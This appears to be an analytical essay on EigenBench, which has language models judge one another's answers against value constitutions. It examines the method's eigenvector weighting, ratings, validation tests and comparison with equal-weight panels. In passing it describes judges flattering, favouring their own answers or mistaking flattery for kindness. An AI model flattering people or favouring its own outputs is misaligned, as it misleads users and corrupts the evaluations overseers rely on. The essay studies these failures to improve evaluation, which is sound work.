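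| Row | Strength 4 | Strength 2 | Strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all, no ties | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Win shares, no ties | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Best of all, λ = 1 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Win shares, λ = 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Win shares are flatter because a weak model still wins some comparisons with other weak models, though it has little chance of being the best of all. The difference grows with the number of models. Suppose there are no ties and one of 37 models is twice as strong as each of the other 36. Its best-of-all entry is 5.3%, compared with 2.6% for each of the others, while its win share is 3.6%, compared with 2.7% for each of the others.

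Best-of-all rows are also convenient because, without ties, the ratio of two candidates' entries is always the ratio of their strengths. The ratio of their win shares can change when other candidates are added or removed.

But judges in EigenBench only compare answers in pairs. The formula extrapolates from these comparisons to how often a judge would pick each candidate's answer as the best of all, and the result can be wrong when a candidate's quality is uneven. For example, suppose X writes the best of three answers on half of the scenarios and the worst on the other half, while Y and Z are evenly matched. Every pair then splits its comparisons equally, so all three strengths are the same and each candidate gets a third of the judge's trust. If the judge chose the best of the three answers to each scenario, X would get half.

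### Sharper rows can change the ranking

In the three-model example from the first section, B leads the equal-weight average of the rows and A leads once the judges have unequal weights. Sharper rows are enough to put A ahead without any weighting. A simple way to sharpen a row is to square its entries and divide by their sum, which turns judge A's row of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 into 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. No judge changes its order of preference. Fitting Bradley–Terry strengths to each judge's 60 verdicts, as EigenBench would if there were no ties and d was large enough, has a milder effect in the same direction:

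| Rows | Equal-weight average (A, B, C) | Trust scores (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Win shares | 0.367, 0.400, 0.233 | 0.415, 0.372, 0.213 |
| Fitted strengths | 0.417, 0.410, 0.173 | 0.510, 0.332, 0.158 |
| Squared win shares | 0.438, 0.414, 0.148 | 0.581, 0.310, 0.110 |

Two judges rank model A first and model B second, while a third ranks B first and A last. Sharper rows give more credit for first place and less for second, so they favour A. An evaluator might reasonably want sharper or flatter rows, depending on whether a model that most judges rate highly and one rates poorly should beat a model that every judge rates as at least acceptable.

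The row formula alone can reverse a ranking, so a difference between EigenBench scores and win rates doesn't show that weighting the judges mattered. Comparing the trust scores with the equal-weight average of the same matrix's rows would isolate the effect of the weighting.

### Why the ratings look like Elo

The first section's formula for turning a trust score t into a rating, 1500 + 400 log10(Nt), fits best-of-all rows particularly well. Suppose that all judges see the same strengths and never declare ties. Every row of the trust matrix is then the same, with s_j / Σ_k s_k as the entry for candidate j. A weighted average of identical rows is that same row whatever the weights, so the trust scores are simply the shares of strength. The difference between the ratings of j and k is

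400 log10(N t_j) − 400 log10(N t_k) = 400 log10(s_j / s_k)

This is the ordinary Elo difference under the Bradley–Terry model. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the ratings are 1594, 1473 and 1353. Each 120-point gap means odds of two to one, as in chess. Win-share rows would give 1567, 1500 and 1391, shrinking the first gap to 67 points.

The Elo reading depends on both conditions. If all judges have λ = 1, the gap between the top two candidates falls from 120 to 77 points, although the ratio of wins to losses between them is still two to one. Disagreement among judges causes a larger error. With fitted strengths in the three-model example, A's rating is 75 points above B's, which would mean A wins 61% of their comparisons if the Elo reading held. But a judge picked at random from the three would prefer A's answer to B's only 49% of the time. The gap mainly reflects the verdicts of judges A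 and B, which have most of the weight and favor A's answers.

The ratings also depend on which models take part, because a model with an average trust score is always rated 1500. Adding a weak model would therefore raise the other models' ratings. ValueArena includes GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every run and shifts the ratings so that these three average 1500. It still advises readers to treat comparisons between constitutions as rough, because a model that is average in goodness may not be average in other traits.

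ValueArena also departs from the original method by calculating the displayed ratings from fitted strengths instead of trust scores, using the rows of its trust matrix to record how far judges agree with the overall ranking, and adding equal-weight damping. A trust score on ValueArena therefore describes a model's reliability as a judge, whereas in the original EigenBench it is also the model's result as a candidate.

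### Are kinder models better judges of kindness?

Using one score for both roles requires the premise from the first section, that models which fit the constitution better are also better judges of it. Chang and colleagues called this their key insight in their conference talk, although in their paper they doubt that it holds for plain speech. That doubt also seems to apply to their own constitution for conservatism, since a judge needn't be conservative to notice that an answer defends private property.

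The premise looks even weaker for traits that could impair judgment. Suppose a constitution favours compliance, and the top-scoring model goes along with almost anything. When it assesses an answer, it may be inclined to rate the answer highly, because people who ask for an assessment usually hope for a favourable one. A perceptive but less compliant model would probably spot excessive compliance more reliably, yet the eigenvector would give it less weight.

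EigenBench partly addresses this objection by having judges compare two answers, so a lenient judge can't give both a win. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which tests models as judges of chatbots' psychological safety, shows how much leniency can matter when judges mark answers one at a time. Gemini marked 9.7% of responses to users in crisis as failures, while Claude marked 30.8%. Leniency cancels out in a comparison if the judge applies it equally to both answers, but favouritism towards particular answers remains. Gemini gave its own responses an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave the same responses 3.16.

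This is also a reason for caution about the "direct judgments" that Chang and colleagues propose in their talk, which would make EigenBench's computation grow with the square of the number of models instead of the cube. If direct judgments involve rating answers one at a time, differences in judges' leniency could return.

An EigenBench judge is also under less pressure to please than a chatbot talking to a user, because it assesses text by an unnamed author who isn't part of the conversation. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to compare a model's independent opinion of what someone did or believes with what the model tells that person directly. The arrangement is meant to reduce the pressure to flatter, but the model may still do so.

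If a compliant judge can't tell the answers apart, its verdicts will be mostly ties, contradictions that are counted as ties, or noise, so its row of the trust matrix will be nearly flat. Even with a large weight, such a judge would act much like equal-weight damping and pull the scores together without favouring any model. A judge with a consistent misunderstanding is more dangerous. A model that mistakes flattery for kindness will prefer the flatterer's answer in both orders, even after careful reflection. If enough of the other judges share the mistake, flatterers will get the highest scores and then the most influence over what counts as kind.

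The original EigenBench rule also works poorly when the constitution describes something bad. With ValueArena's constitution for misalignment, for example, the most misaligned models would have the most say in which models are misaligned, though they would be a poor choice of judges. ValueArena's own rule avoids this by basing trust in a judge on agreement rather than on the judge's rating as a candidate.

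Little evidence directly addresses whether the premise holds for values. The closest recent test is *VALCON* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which asked models to write examples that followed or violated 158 principles, such as advising sensible precautions instead of violent revenge. Each model later judged its own examples without seeing what it had intended. Agreement between judgment and intention ranged from 71.0% for Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct to 99.8% for GPT-5.1 with Chinese prompts.

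Models score low on consistency in this test mostly because they write examples that don't carry out their intentions. Wu and colleagues examined 200 of the mismatches and attributed 82% to this problem and 15% to the model's judgment. The version of Qwen3-Next that reasons before answering reached 98.9%, compared with 71.0% for the version that doesn't. The two versions probably don't differ that much in their values, so the gap more likely reflects the extra reasoning. The test shows that most models can recognise their own good and bad examples, but not that models which behave better by default are better judges of others.

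The first section reported conflicting evidence for tasks with right answers, partly because the studies correlate different things. *Do Before You Judge* found that, across 11 models, those that answered more questions correctly also tended to judge answers better. But on individual questions, after controlling for whether the answer under review was right, a model's success in answering a question had little to do with its success in judging an answer it hadn't written. Of 33 correlations, 25 were below 0.3 and none exceeded 0.5. The comparison between models is more relevant to EigenBench, which gives each judge a single weight for all scenarios, and it favours the premise. However, the models that did well at both may simply have been more capable in general, and more capable models aren't necessarily kinder.

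A single weight per judge may also be too crude. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) tested seven judges on different kinds of error. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the strongest judge overall but came last at noticing omissions, while GPT-4o-mini, the weakest overall, tied for first. The judges were only 10 percentage points apart on omissions, with 50 items each, so their exact order means little. Still, a judge could plausibly be good at recognising compassion but poor at noticing who a decision leaves out, and the kindness constitution covers both. Because EigenBench collects a separate verdict on each criterion, it could calculate a trust matrix for each one and weight the judges differently on each.

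## EigenBench: what its tests show

Traits such as kindness have no answer key, so Chang and colleagues had to test EigenBench indirectly. They ran it on science questions that do have a key, compared the models' verdicts with people's, and changed the models, scenarios and constitution to see how far the scores moved. The models all date from 2025 or earlier and newer ones have since overtaken them, so the rankings are out of date, but the tests are still useful for judging the method.

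### Eight models, three constitutions

The main results rank eight models on three constitutions, kindness, conservatism and deep ecology, with about 30,000 comparisons for each. Chang and colleagues also asked each model to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly it agreed with each criterion, and averaged its answers to get a self-rating. The table gives each model's score, where 1500 is average, followed by its self-rating.

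| Model | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 (7.00) | 1505 (5.80) | 1530 (5.25) |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 (7.00) | 1452 (6.30) | 1526 (6.58) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 (6.13) | 1520 (4.80) | 1482 (5.25) |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 (6.88) | 1439 (6.60) | 1603 (7.00) |
| GPT-4.1 | 1489 (6.50) | 1505 (6.60) | 1450 (6.67) |
| Grok 4 | 1484 (7.00) | 1529 (6.67) | 1426 (6.33) |
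| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 (6.25) | 1516 (6.00) | 1435 (6.67) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 (6.50) | 1514 (6.10) | 1472 (6.17) |

Kimi K2 came first on deep ecology and last on conservatism, and Grok 4 did the reverse. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.85. The judges evidently responded to the constitution, since if they had simply liked certain models' answers, the same models would have ranked highest both times. The conservatism ranking is close, with six models within 24 points of one another.

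Models' self-ratings predict their scores poorly. The correlation is 0.39 for kindness, −0.35 for conservatism and 0.08 for deep ecology, and with only eight models, none is clearly different from zero. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness but came sixth. Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest self-rating on all three constitutions (tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro on deep ecology) but came third for kindness, second for conservatism and fourth for deep ecology.

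Chang and colleagues describe this as a gap between stated and revealed values. Part of the gap may come from how models use a rating scale. For example, Kimi K2 rated itself 6.6 or higher on all three constitutions, including the two on which its scores were furthest apart. The gap is a good reason not to rely on surveys of models, but it isn't evidence that the EigenBench scores are right.

The scores also describe only typical behaviour. Chang and colleagues distinguish this average-case alignment from the worst case. A high average could easily hide rare but catastrophic failures.

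### Science questions without the answer key

GPQA is a set of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. Chang and colleagues had 15 models answer them and then judge one another's answers without a constitution or the answer key. A judge saw the options that two candidates had chosen and picked the one it thought right. If both had chosen the same option, the comparison counted as a tie.

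| Model | GPQA accuracy | Trust score | Rank by trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 84.0% | 0.0737 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.5% | 0.0756 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 75.8% | 0.0681 | 8 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 72.9% | 0.0758 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 0.0735 | 4 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 68.4% | 0.0706 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.6% | 0.0679 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.1% | 0.0717 | 5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.2% | 0.0686 | 7 |
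| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 51.5% | 0.0651 | 11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5% | 0.0660 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.0% | 0.0627 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.7% | 0.0595 | 13 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 40.2% | 0.0531 | 14 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.8% | 0.0481 | 15 |

The two rankings order 12 of the 105 pairs of models differently. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, is therefore 0.77 (1 − 2 × 12/105). A random order would match this closely about once in 200,000 tries.

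Chance is a low bar, because judges with any knowledge of science should beat it. The method also separated strong models from weak ones very well, but its mistakes cluster among the strong ones. The nine most accurate models have the nine highest trust scores, but 11 of the 36 pairs among them are in the wrong order, and a random order of those nine would do at least as well 9% of the time. Kimi K2, third by accuracy, ranks just behind Llama 4 Scout by trust score, although Scout's accuracy is almost 19 points lower.

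Ties may be part of the reason. Two models that are right 80% and 75% of the time must give the same answer to at least 55% of the questions, and those questions don't help distinguish them. Another possible reason is that the accuracies come from an online leaderboard, where the models may have answered under different conditions.

A judge without the answer key can only prefer the answer it believes, so a candidate earns trust by giving answers that other models believe. Suppose 12 of the 15 models share a misconception and answer B, while three correctly answer C. The 12 would presumably choose B over C every time, and the three would lose trust for answering correctly. ValueArena similarly warns that, when judging values, down-weighting unreliable judges helps somewhat, but whatever the judges systematically agree on will still look like the truth.

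A much simpler method, marking every model against the most common answer to each question, also rewards agreement. Chang and colleagues report no such baseline, and it might have done just as well. The 15 models' accuracies average 60%. If each model were right 60% of the time, with independent mistakes spread evenly over the three wrong options, the most common answer would be right on about 97% of the questions. Real models share mistakes and find the same questions hard, so the actual figure would be lower.

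GPQA favours any method based on agreement, because models that know the right answer converge on it while wrong guesses scatter. Judgments of kindness may not work this way, because judges can share a mistake, such as taking flattery for kindness. *Measuring AI Values* (Levine, 2026), a talk by one of EigenBench's creators, presents the GPQA result as a sign that the method works for both facts and values. The result is decent evidence about facts, but extending it to values assumes that good behaviour and good judgment go together, and GPQA doesn't test that assumption for kindness.

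### Seven human judges

Seven volunteers, including some of the paper's authors, judged answers from the same eight models. Chang and colleagues computed a row of trust for each person and measured the distance between two judges by adding up the absolute differences between their rows. The distance is 0 for identical rows and 2 for judges who trust entirely different candidates.

The printed average distance is 0.3133 between people and 0.313 between people and models. Chang and colleagues conclude in their slides that the two distances are approximately the same. But seven of the 49 entries in the table of distances between people are each person's distance to themselves, which is always zero. Without those entries, the average distance between people is 0.3133 × 49/42, or about 0.366.

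The correction helps the paper's case. By the corrected figure, people differ more from one another than from the models, so a model's row would on average be a better guide to a person's judgment than another person's row.

A judge with no opinions can also do well on this measure. If one person divides their trust between two candidates 0.8 to 0.2 and another divides it 0.2 to 0.8, the distance between these people is 1.2. A judge that always declares a tie has a row of 0.5 and 0.5, which is only 0.6 from each of them. To show that the models share human judgment, rather than just having rows near the middle, one would want to know how far a completely flat row is from the seven people.

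Noise could have a similar effect. The people probably cast far fewer verdicts than the models, so their rows would contain more random error. A comparison between two people would include this extra error twice, rather than once as in a comparison between a person and a model.

In an earlier version of the test, the two people were 0.400 apart, and on average the models were much closer to one another than to either person. Models that learned from similar data may share preferences that people don't, and the eigenvector would count these as consensus. According to the conference abstract, EigenBench's judgments "align closely with those of human evaluators". Seven people, including some who designed the benchmark, are too few to establish this for people in general.

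### Personas and character training

Measuring a model's own character would have little point if its score depended entirely on its instructions, so Chang and colleagues tested whether it does. They ran each of five models without a persona and with utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate personas. All 25 combinations judged one another on kindness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the empathetic persona came first.

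Chang and colleagues then averaged each model's five trust scores and found that the variance of these five averages was 21% of the variance of all 25 scores. They attribute this share to the model and the other 79% to the persona, and conclude that models have dispositions that persist across prompts.

On its own, 21% is weak evidence for that conclusion. In a five-by-five table of randomly shuffled scores, the model averages would account for 17% of the variance on average. The 79% combines the general effect of each persona with effects specific to one pairing of model and persona, such as a model that makes an unusually kind Taoist. If the personas move all five models by similar amounts, these pairing effects are small and the 21% reflects real differences between the models. If they don't, the 21% could be an accident of which five personas Chang and colleagues chose. Separating the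 two parts of the 79% would show which is the case.

The large share for personas is unsurprising, because three of the five prompts call for more or less what the constitution rewards. The utilitarian persona is "a helpful and kind assistant", the Taoist one offers "gentle and kind guidance", and the empathetic one is compassionate. The corporate one, by contrast, puts business objectives first.

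Personas also affect how a model judges, though perhaps not drastically. In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku took on the personas of 20 historical figures. In the two-dimensional fit, every judge's lens had two positive numbers, so all 20 rewarded the same two qualities and differed only in how much credit they gave each.

Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to give it a certain character, and Chang and colleagues propose EigenBench as a way to check whether this has worked. In another test, they used a version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned with Open Character Training, a published method, and a constitution for a loving character. The judges then used the same constitution as their criteria.

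| Model | Score on the Loving constitution |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 1426 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to be loving | 1573 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to be loving | 1579 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1468 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1447 |
| Mistral 7B | 1434 |

Fine-tuning raised the score by 147 points, or 2.3 times as much trust, and a prompt raised it by about as much. EigenBench can clearly detect a large change in manner. Many of the criteria concern tone, such as warmth, calm and gentle encouragement, so the change was probably easy to see. A subtler change, such as becoming more honest but less pleasant, would be a harder test.

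The two loving versions were also two of the six judges. Their ratings, converted back to trust scores, give them 52% of the judging weight. If they favour loving answers more strongly than the other judges do, some of the 147 points come from their own verdicts. Recomputing the scores from only the other four judges' rows would show how many.

### Changing the scenarios, the wording and the field

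Chang and colleagues ran the kindness test on five models with scenarios from r/AskReddit, then repeated it with AIRiskDilemmas and OpenAssistant. The last two columns give the change from the r/AskReddit score:

| Model | Score on r/AskReddit | Change on AIRiskDilemmas | Change on OpenAssistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1567 | −24 | +1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | +8 | −70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1478 | −45 | −75 |
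| Grok 4 | 1468 | +25 | +91 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1419 | +49 | +29 |

EigenBench calls the scores relatively consistent, while noting that Grok 4 did much better on OpenAssistant and GPT-4.1 did worse on both alternative scenario sets. That description seems generous. Gemini 2.5 Pro always came first, but Grok 4 gained 91 points between r/AskReddit and OpenAssistant, and Claude 4 Sonnet lost 70. Three of the ten pairs of models changed order. These changes may not be a fault in the method, because a model can be kind when someone asks about the purpose of life and less kind when someone asks it to introduce itself. However, a kindness score then applies to a particular set of scenarios.

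The wording of the constitution mattered less. Each of the five models wrote a constitution for conservatism from Russell Kirk's ten principles, and Chang and colleagues ran EigenBench with each version. No model's score had a standard deviation above 16 points across the versions, and models didn't seem to benefit from having written the criteria. But all five versions came from the same source and prompt, so the test covers paraphrases of one idea of conservatism, not rival ideas. The six models in the main conservatism ranking also scored closely enough that even 16 points could change their order.

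Adding models to the population changed the original models' ratings little. Chang and colleagues started with four models and added Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 4 Sonnet or both. They held the four original models' average trust constant to keep the ratings comparable. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed between 1564 and 1575 and DeepSeek v3 between 1423 and 1428. With both models added, Grok 4 fell from 1501 to 1478, while GPT-4.1 rose from 1482 to 1487 and overtook it.

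Mutual favouritism between models from the same company doesn't explain the score changes, since Claude 4 Sonnet gained 13 points when Claude 3.5 Haiku joined, but Claude 3.5 Haiku lost 7 points when Claude 4 Sonnet joined. The test covered only two newcomers, which is a small number for a method whose scores depend on which models take part.

### How many comparisons are enough

Random error in the verdicts is the easiest problem to fix, since more verdicts reduce it. Chang and colleagues measured how fast this happens in the run with 37 models. They computed trust scores from two separate samples of the comparisons and measured the gap between the two sets of scores, then repeated this for samples of different sizes. With s comparisons in a sample, the gap closely followed

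gap = 10.758 × s^(−0.528)

An exponent of −0.5 would mean that the gap shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Averages of independent observations usually converge at this rate because their random errors partly cancel. With the measured exponent, four times as many comparisons roughly halve the gap, and about 78 times as many cut it to a tenth.

Levine reports that the trust matrix as a whole converges faster, with an exponent of −0.80. This exponent describes the distance from a limiting matrix, not the distance between two separate samples. If the matrix fitted to all the data stands in for that limit, each sample is compared with a matrix fitted partly to that same sample. The distance must then fall to zero as the sample approaches the full data set, which would make convergence look faster than it is.

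For the original five models, Chang and colleagues also fitted curves to the widths of the 95% confidence intervals. With 32,000 comparisons, the curves give widths between 0.005 and 0.013 for trust scores that average 0.2. Around an average score, a width of 0.013 is only about 11 points on the Elo-style scale.

By comparison, Grok 4 gained 91 points from a change of scenarios. At this sample size, the choice of scenarios matters far more than random error in the verdicts. More verdicts also can't remove a mistake that the judges share, because both samples would contain it and the gap between them would still shrink at the expected rate.

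### Verdicts, fitted model and eigenvector

EigenBench scores can go wrong if the judges give poor verdicts, the fitted model distorts those verdicts, or the eigenvector gives weight to the wrong judges. The human comparison mostly checks the verdicts. It uses the rows of the trust matrix before any weighting, so its result doesn't depend on the eigenvector. The Loving test and the changes of scenario and wording also mainly check the verdicts, since they show whether judges notice a difference in behaviour or in the criteria.

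The sampling tests give an idea of how much data the fitted model needs to produce stable rows and scores, but stable scores can still be wrong. The previous section's comparison of different numbers of dimensions also concerns the fitted model.

The tests provide much less evidence about the eigenvector step. Adding models changes the judges' weights, but it also adds new verdicts and new opponents, so the small changes in that test can't be traced to the weighting. The persona scores come from the eigenvector, but nobody knows what the right scores would have been. GPQA has an outside standard, but the result there depends on all three stages at once. Chang and colleagues don't report the equal-weight average of the rows, which would isolate the last stage. The weights in the GPQA run differed by a factor of 1.6 at most, so they could do little to change the ranking.

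## Eigenvector scores and win rates compared

If every judge gives candidate A more trust than candidate B, no set of weights can put B first. If the judges disagree and A leads under equal weights, weighting them puts B first only if the judges who favour B get enough extra weight to overcome that lead.

The right baseline for the eigenvector scores is the equal-weight average of the trust matrix's rows. When the rows hold shares of wins and every judge compares every pair equally often, that average is the win rate multiplied by 2/N, where N is the number of models, so both rank the models in the same order. In the three-model example, A's win rate of 55% gives an average of 0.367, and B's 60% gives 0.400.

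### How weighting moves a score

A candidate's trust score t_j is the sum of the judges' trust in it, T_ij, weighted by the judges' own scores t_i. Writing each weight as 1/N plus a deviation splits the score into two parts:

t_j = (1/N) Σ_i T_ij + Σ_i (t_i − 1/N) T_ij

The first part is the equal-weight average, and the second is the shift that weighting causes. In the three-model example, judge A's weight is 0.081 above a third, judge B's is 0.039 above it, and judge C's is 0.120 below it. Multiplying these deviations by each judge's row gives every judge's contribution to the shift:

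| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.367 | 0.400 | 0.233 |
| Judge A's extra weight | +0.041 | +0.024 | +0.016 |
| Judge B's extra weight | +0.019 | +0.014 | +0.006 |
| Judge C's lost weight | −0.012 | −0.066 | −0.042 |
| Trust score | 0.415 | 0.372 | 0.213 |

Model A gains 0.048 and B loses 0.028. Most of B's loss comes from judge C, its strongest supporter.

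The shift also equals N times the covariance between the judges' own scores and the trust they give the candidate. The deviations of the weights add up to zero, so subtracting the candidate's average trust from every T_ij leaves the sum unchanged. Each term is then a judge's weight deviation times its trust deviation, and the sum of these products is N times the covariance. A candidate therefore gains from weighting if high-scoring judges trust it more than low-scoring judges do, but not from general popularity, which is already in the average.

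A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, so the shift can also be written as

shift = V × (standard deviation of the trust in j) × (correlation)

where V is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For model A, this is 0.26 × 0.189 × 0.98, or 0.048 again. If the judges have nearly equal scores, or nearly agree about the candidate, or disagree in a way unrelated to their scores, the shift is close to zero.

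### A limit on the shift

The trust scores alone put a limit on how much the weighting can have done. Let D be half the sum of the weights' distances from 1/N:

D = ½ Σ_i |t_i − 1/N|

The weights above 1/N exceed it by D in total, and the others fall short by the same amount. Weighting therefore moves a share D of the judging power from some judges to others. It has the largest possible effect on a candidate if all of that share moves from the judge who trusts the candidate least to the judge who trusts it most, so

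|shift| ≤ D × (highest trust in j − lowest trust in j)

In the example, D is 0.120. The judges' trust in A ranges from 0.10 to 0.50, so A's score can move by at most 0.048. It moves by exactly that much because judges A and B, which gain weight, both give A the highest trust.

The same argument applies to the gap between two candidates, A and B. A judge's margin is its trust in A minus its trust in B. Weighting can change the gap by at most D times the spread of the margins. In the example, the margins are 0.20, 0.15 and −0.45, a spread of 0.65, so the limit is 0.078. B leads by 0.033 under equal weights, but weighting changes the gap by 0.076, which puts A ahead.

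### The limit applied to EigenBench

Chang and colleagues published the trust scores from their test on GPQA, a set of science questions whose answers the models judged without the answer key. The 15 models' scores run from 0.048 to 0.076, where equal weights would give each model 0.067, and D is 0.0455. Weighting therefore moved a model's score by at most about 4.5% of the spread in the trust it received. Chang and colleagues didn't make this calculation, and their paper gives no equal-weight ranking to compare it with.

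The paper also doesn't give the trust matrix for this run, so the spread of judges' scores for each model is unknown. If a model's harshest judge gave it 0.04 and its most generous judge 0.10, weighting could have moved its score by up to 0.0027, but only if all the shifted weight passed between those two judges. A more typical case might be a standard deviation of 0.015 among the judges and a correlation of 0.5. Since V is 0.117 here, the shift would then be 0.0009. Four of the 14 gaps between neighbours in the ranking are 0.0005 or less, so weighting could easily have decided the order in those cases. It is less likely to have done so where the gaps are larger.

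Kimi K2 ranks third by accuracy but eighth by trust score. It trails Llama 4 Scout, a less accurate model, by 0.0005. Weighting the judges equally would reverse the two if the judges' margins between the models spanned little more than 0.011 and lined up with the judges' own trust scores. Kimi K2 trails Llama 4 Maverick, another less accurate model, by 0.0054, and reversing that pair would require margins spanning about 0.12, nearly twice the average share of trust. The weighting is therefore unlikely to explain why Kimi K2 ranks so far below its accuracy. It is equally unlikely to explain why the ranking as a whole matches accuracy well, because each pair that changes order moves Kendall's tau, which was 0.77, by only 0.019.

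Knowing the judges' true GPQA accuracies would not have changed this by much. With weights proportional to those accuracies, D would have been 0.109. A model that is right 84% of the time would have counted 2.7 times as much as one that is right 31% of the time, which is still a mild inequality across 15 judges.

Other runs had more unequal weights. For the main EigenBench rankings, the published ratings convert back into trust scores, which give these values of D:

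| Run | Judges | D |
|---|---|---|
| EigenBench, GPQA | 15 | 0.045 |
| EigenBench, conservatism | 8 | 0.068 |
| EigenBench, kindness | 8 | 0.097 |
| Three-model example | 3 | 0.120 |
| EigenBench, deep ecology | 8 | 0.145 |
| EigenBench, Loving | 6 | 0.183 |
| PRD | 5 | 0.465 |

PRD's min–max scaling shifts almost half of the judging power between judges, far more than in the other cases. Among the EigenBench runs, weighting could affect the results most in the Loving test, where two of the six judges were versions of the same model made to be loving.

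The kindness run also gives some evidence of how much judges disagree. The rows of a person and a model differed by 0.313 in total on average, or 0.039 per candidate. If the models' rows differ from one another by as much, the standard deviation of the trust in a candidate is about 0.035. V is 0.22 for this run, so even with a perfect correlation, weighting would move a typical model's score by at most 0.008, or about 10 points on the Elo-style scale for an average model. The models' rows are probably closer together, since in an earlier version of the test the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. A shift of a few points could still reorder Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, which are within 9 points of one another. For weighting alone to put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of second-placed Qwen 3, the margins would have had to span 0.125, as much as an average model's whole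 share of trust.

### Tests with and without weights

Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran one of the few direct comparisons in *Decentralized Arena*. Their system ranks 66 models by having them judge one another's answers in pairs. To avoid comparing every pair of models, it ranks six fully and inserts the others one at a time, using binary search to find each model's rough place and then comparing it with its neighbours.

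The final scores come from a Bradley–Terry fit in which each verdict counts in proportion to the judge's own score. When the scores change, so do the weights, and Yin and colleagues compare the procedure to PageRank. It has no row-normalised trust matrix, but it rests on the same circular idea that strong candidates make good judges. They then removed the weights and measured the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human votes:

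| Questions | Weighted judges | Equal judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.957 | 0.949 |
| Mathematics | 0.959 | 0.953 |

Both differences favour weighting and are larger than the variation from the order in which models join, which had a standard deviation of 0.0019 on MT-Bench over five random orders. But the five runs reused the same models and questions, so they understate how much the result might vary in a new test. Starting from three models instead of six, an arbitrary choice, lowered the MT-Bench figure from 0.957 to 0.948, a change about as large as the differences from weighting.

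Using many judges made more difference than weighting them. With a single judge on MT-Bench, the correlation was 0.815 for LLaMA-3-70B, 0.930 for Gemma-2-27B and 0.938 for Qwen2-70B. LLaMA-3-70B ranked itself first and a newer model from its own family second. Even an equally weighted panel corrects most of this bias, because one judge's favouritism has only a small effect on the total.

*AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) also weights judges by their results as candidates, but the weights hardly differ. Twelve small and medium-sized open models took turns writing a question, and all twelve answered it and marked every answer from 1 to 5. Each judge's weight is the average mark its own answers have received so far, divided by the sum of all the models' averages. After 40 rounds the averages ran from 3.58 to 4.17, which implies weights between 0.078 and 0.090. Equal weights would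 be 0.083, and D is about 0.013.

The limit on the shift applies to marks as well as to shares of trust. Even if one judge gave a model an average of 3 and another gave it 5, AutoBench's final weights could move the model's mark by no more than 0.026. In this run the weighting could do little more than break ties, although Loi and colleagues describe it as amplifying the influence of reliable judges.

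Loi and colleagues' test of the panel is evidence about how the number of judges affects the ranking. The panel's ranking had a rank correlation of 0.78 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and 0.63 with scores on GPQA. When gpt-oss-20b, the highest-scoring model, judged alone, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.59. Loi and colleagues report no run with exactly equal weights, but such a run would presumably have produced almost the same ranking as the panel's.

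These two studies and the PRD experiments suggest that using many judges instead of one can help a great deal, while weighting the judges unequally adds a modest improvement at most. In the PRD experiments, equal weights already ranked the five main models as people did.

### Panels with equal votes

Equal weights can also produce rankings that track accuracy closely. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each wrote 35 questions, answered all 420 and marked one another's answers from 1 to 10, giving 55,440 marks in all. The judges saw the answers without names and in random order. Each model's score is its average mark from the other 11, all weighted equally.

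To check the method against known answers, Margalit and colleagues had the same models answer and mark questions from two existing tests. The correlation between peer scores and accuracy was 0.904 on 264 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 0.873 on 611 mathematics problems from GSM8K. The correlation between EigenBench's published trust scores and GPQA accuracy works out at 0.91. The models and questions differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the methods, but strong agreement with an answer key clearly doesn't require an eigenvector.

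Excluding the marks that models gave themselves probably matters more than weighting would have. On TruthfulQA, those marks had a correlation of only 0.538 with accuracy.

Margalit and colleagues didn't try weighting judges by their own scores, but they did change how the judges' marks combine:

| Method | Rank correlation with the plain average |
|---|---|
| Correct for each judge's severity | 0.993 |
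| Standardise each judge's marks | 0.979 |
| Sequential Elo ratings | 0.755 |

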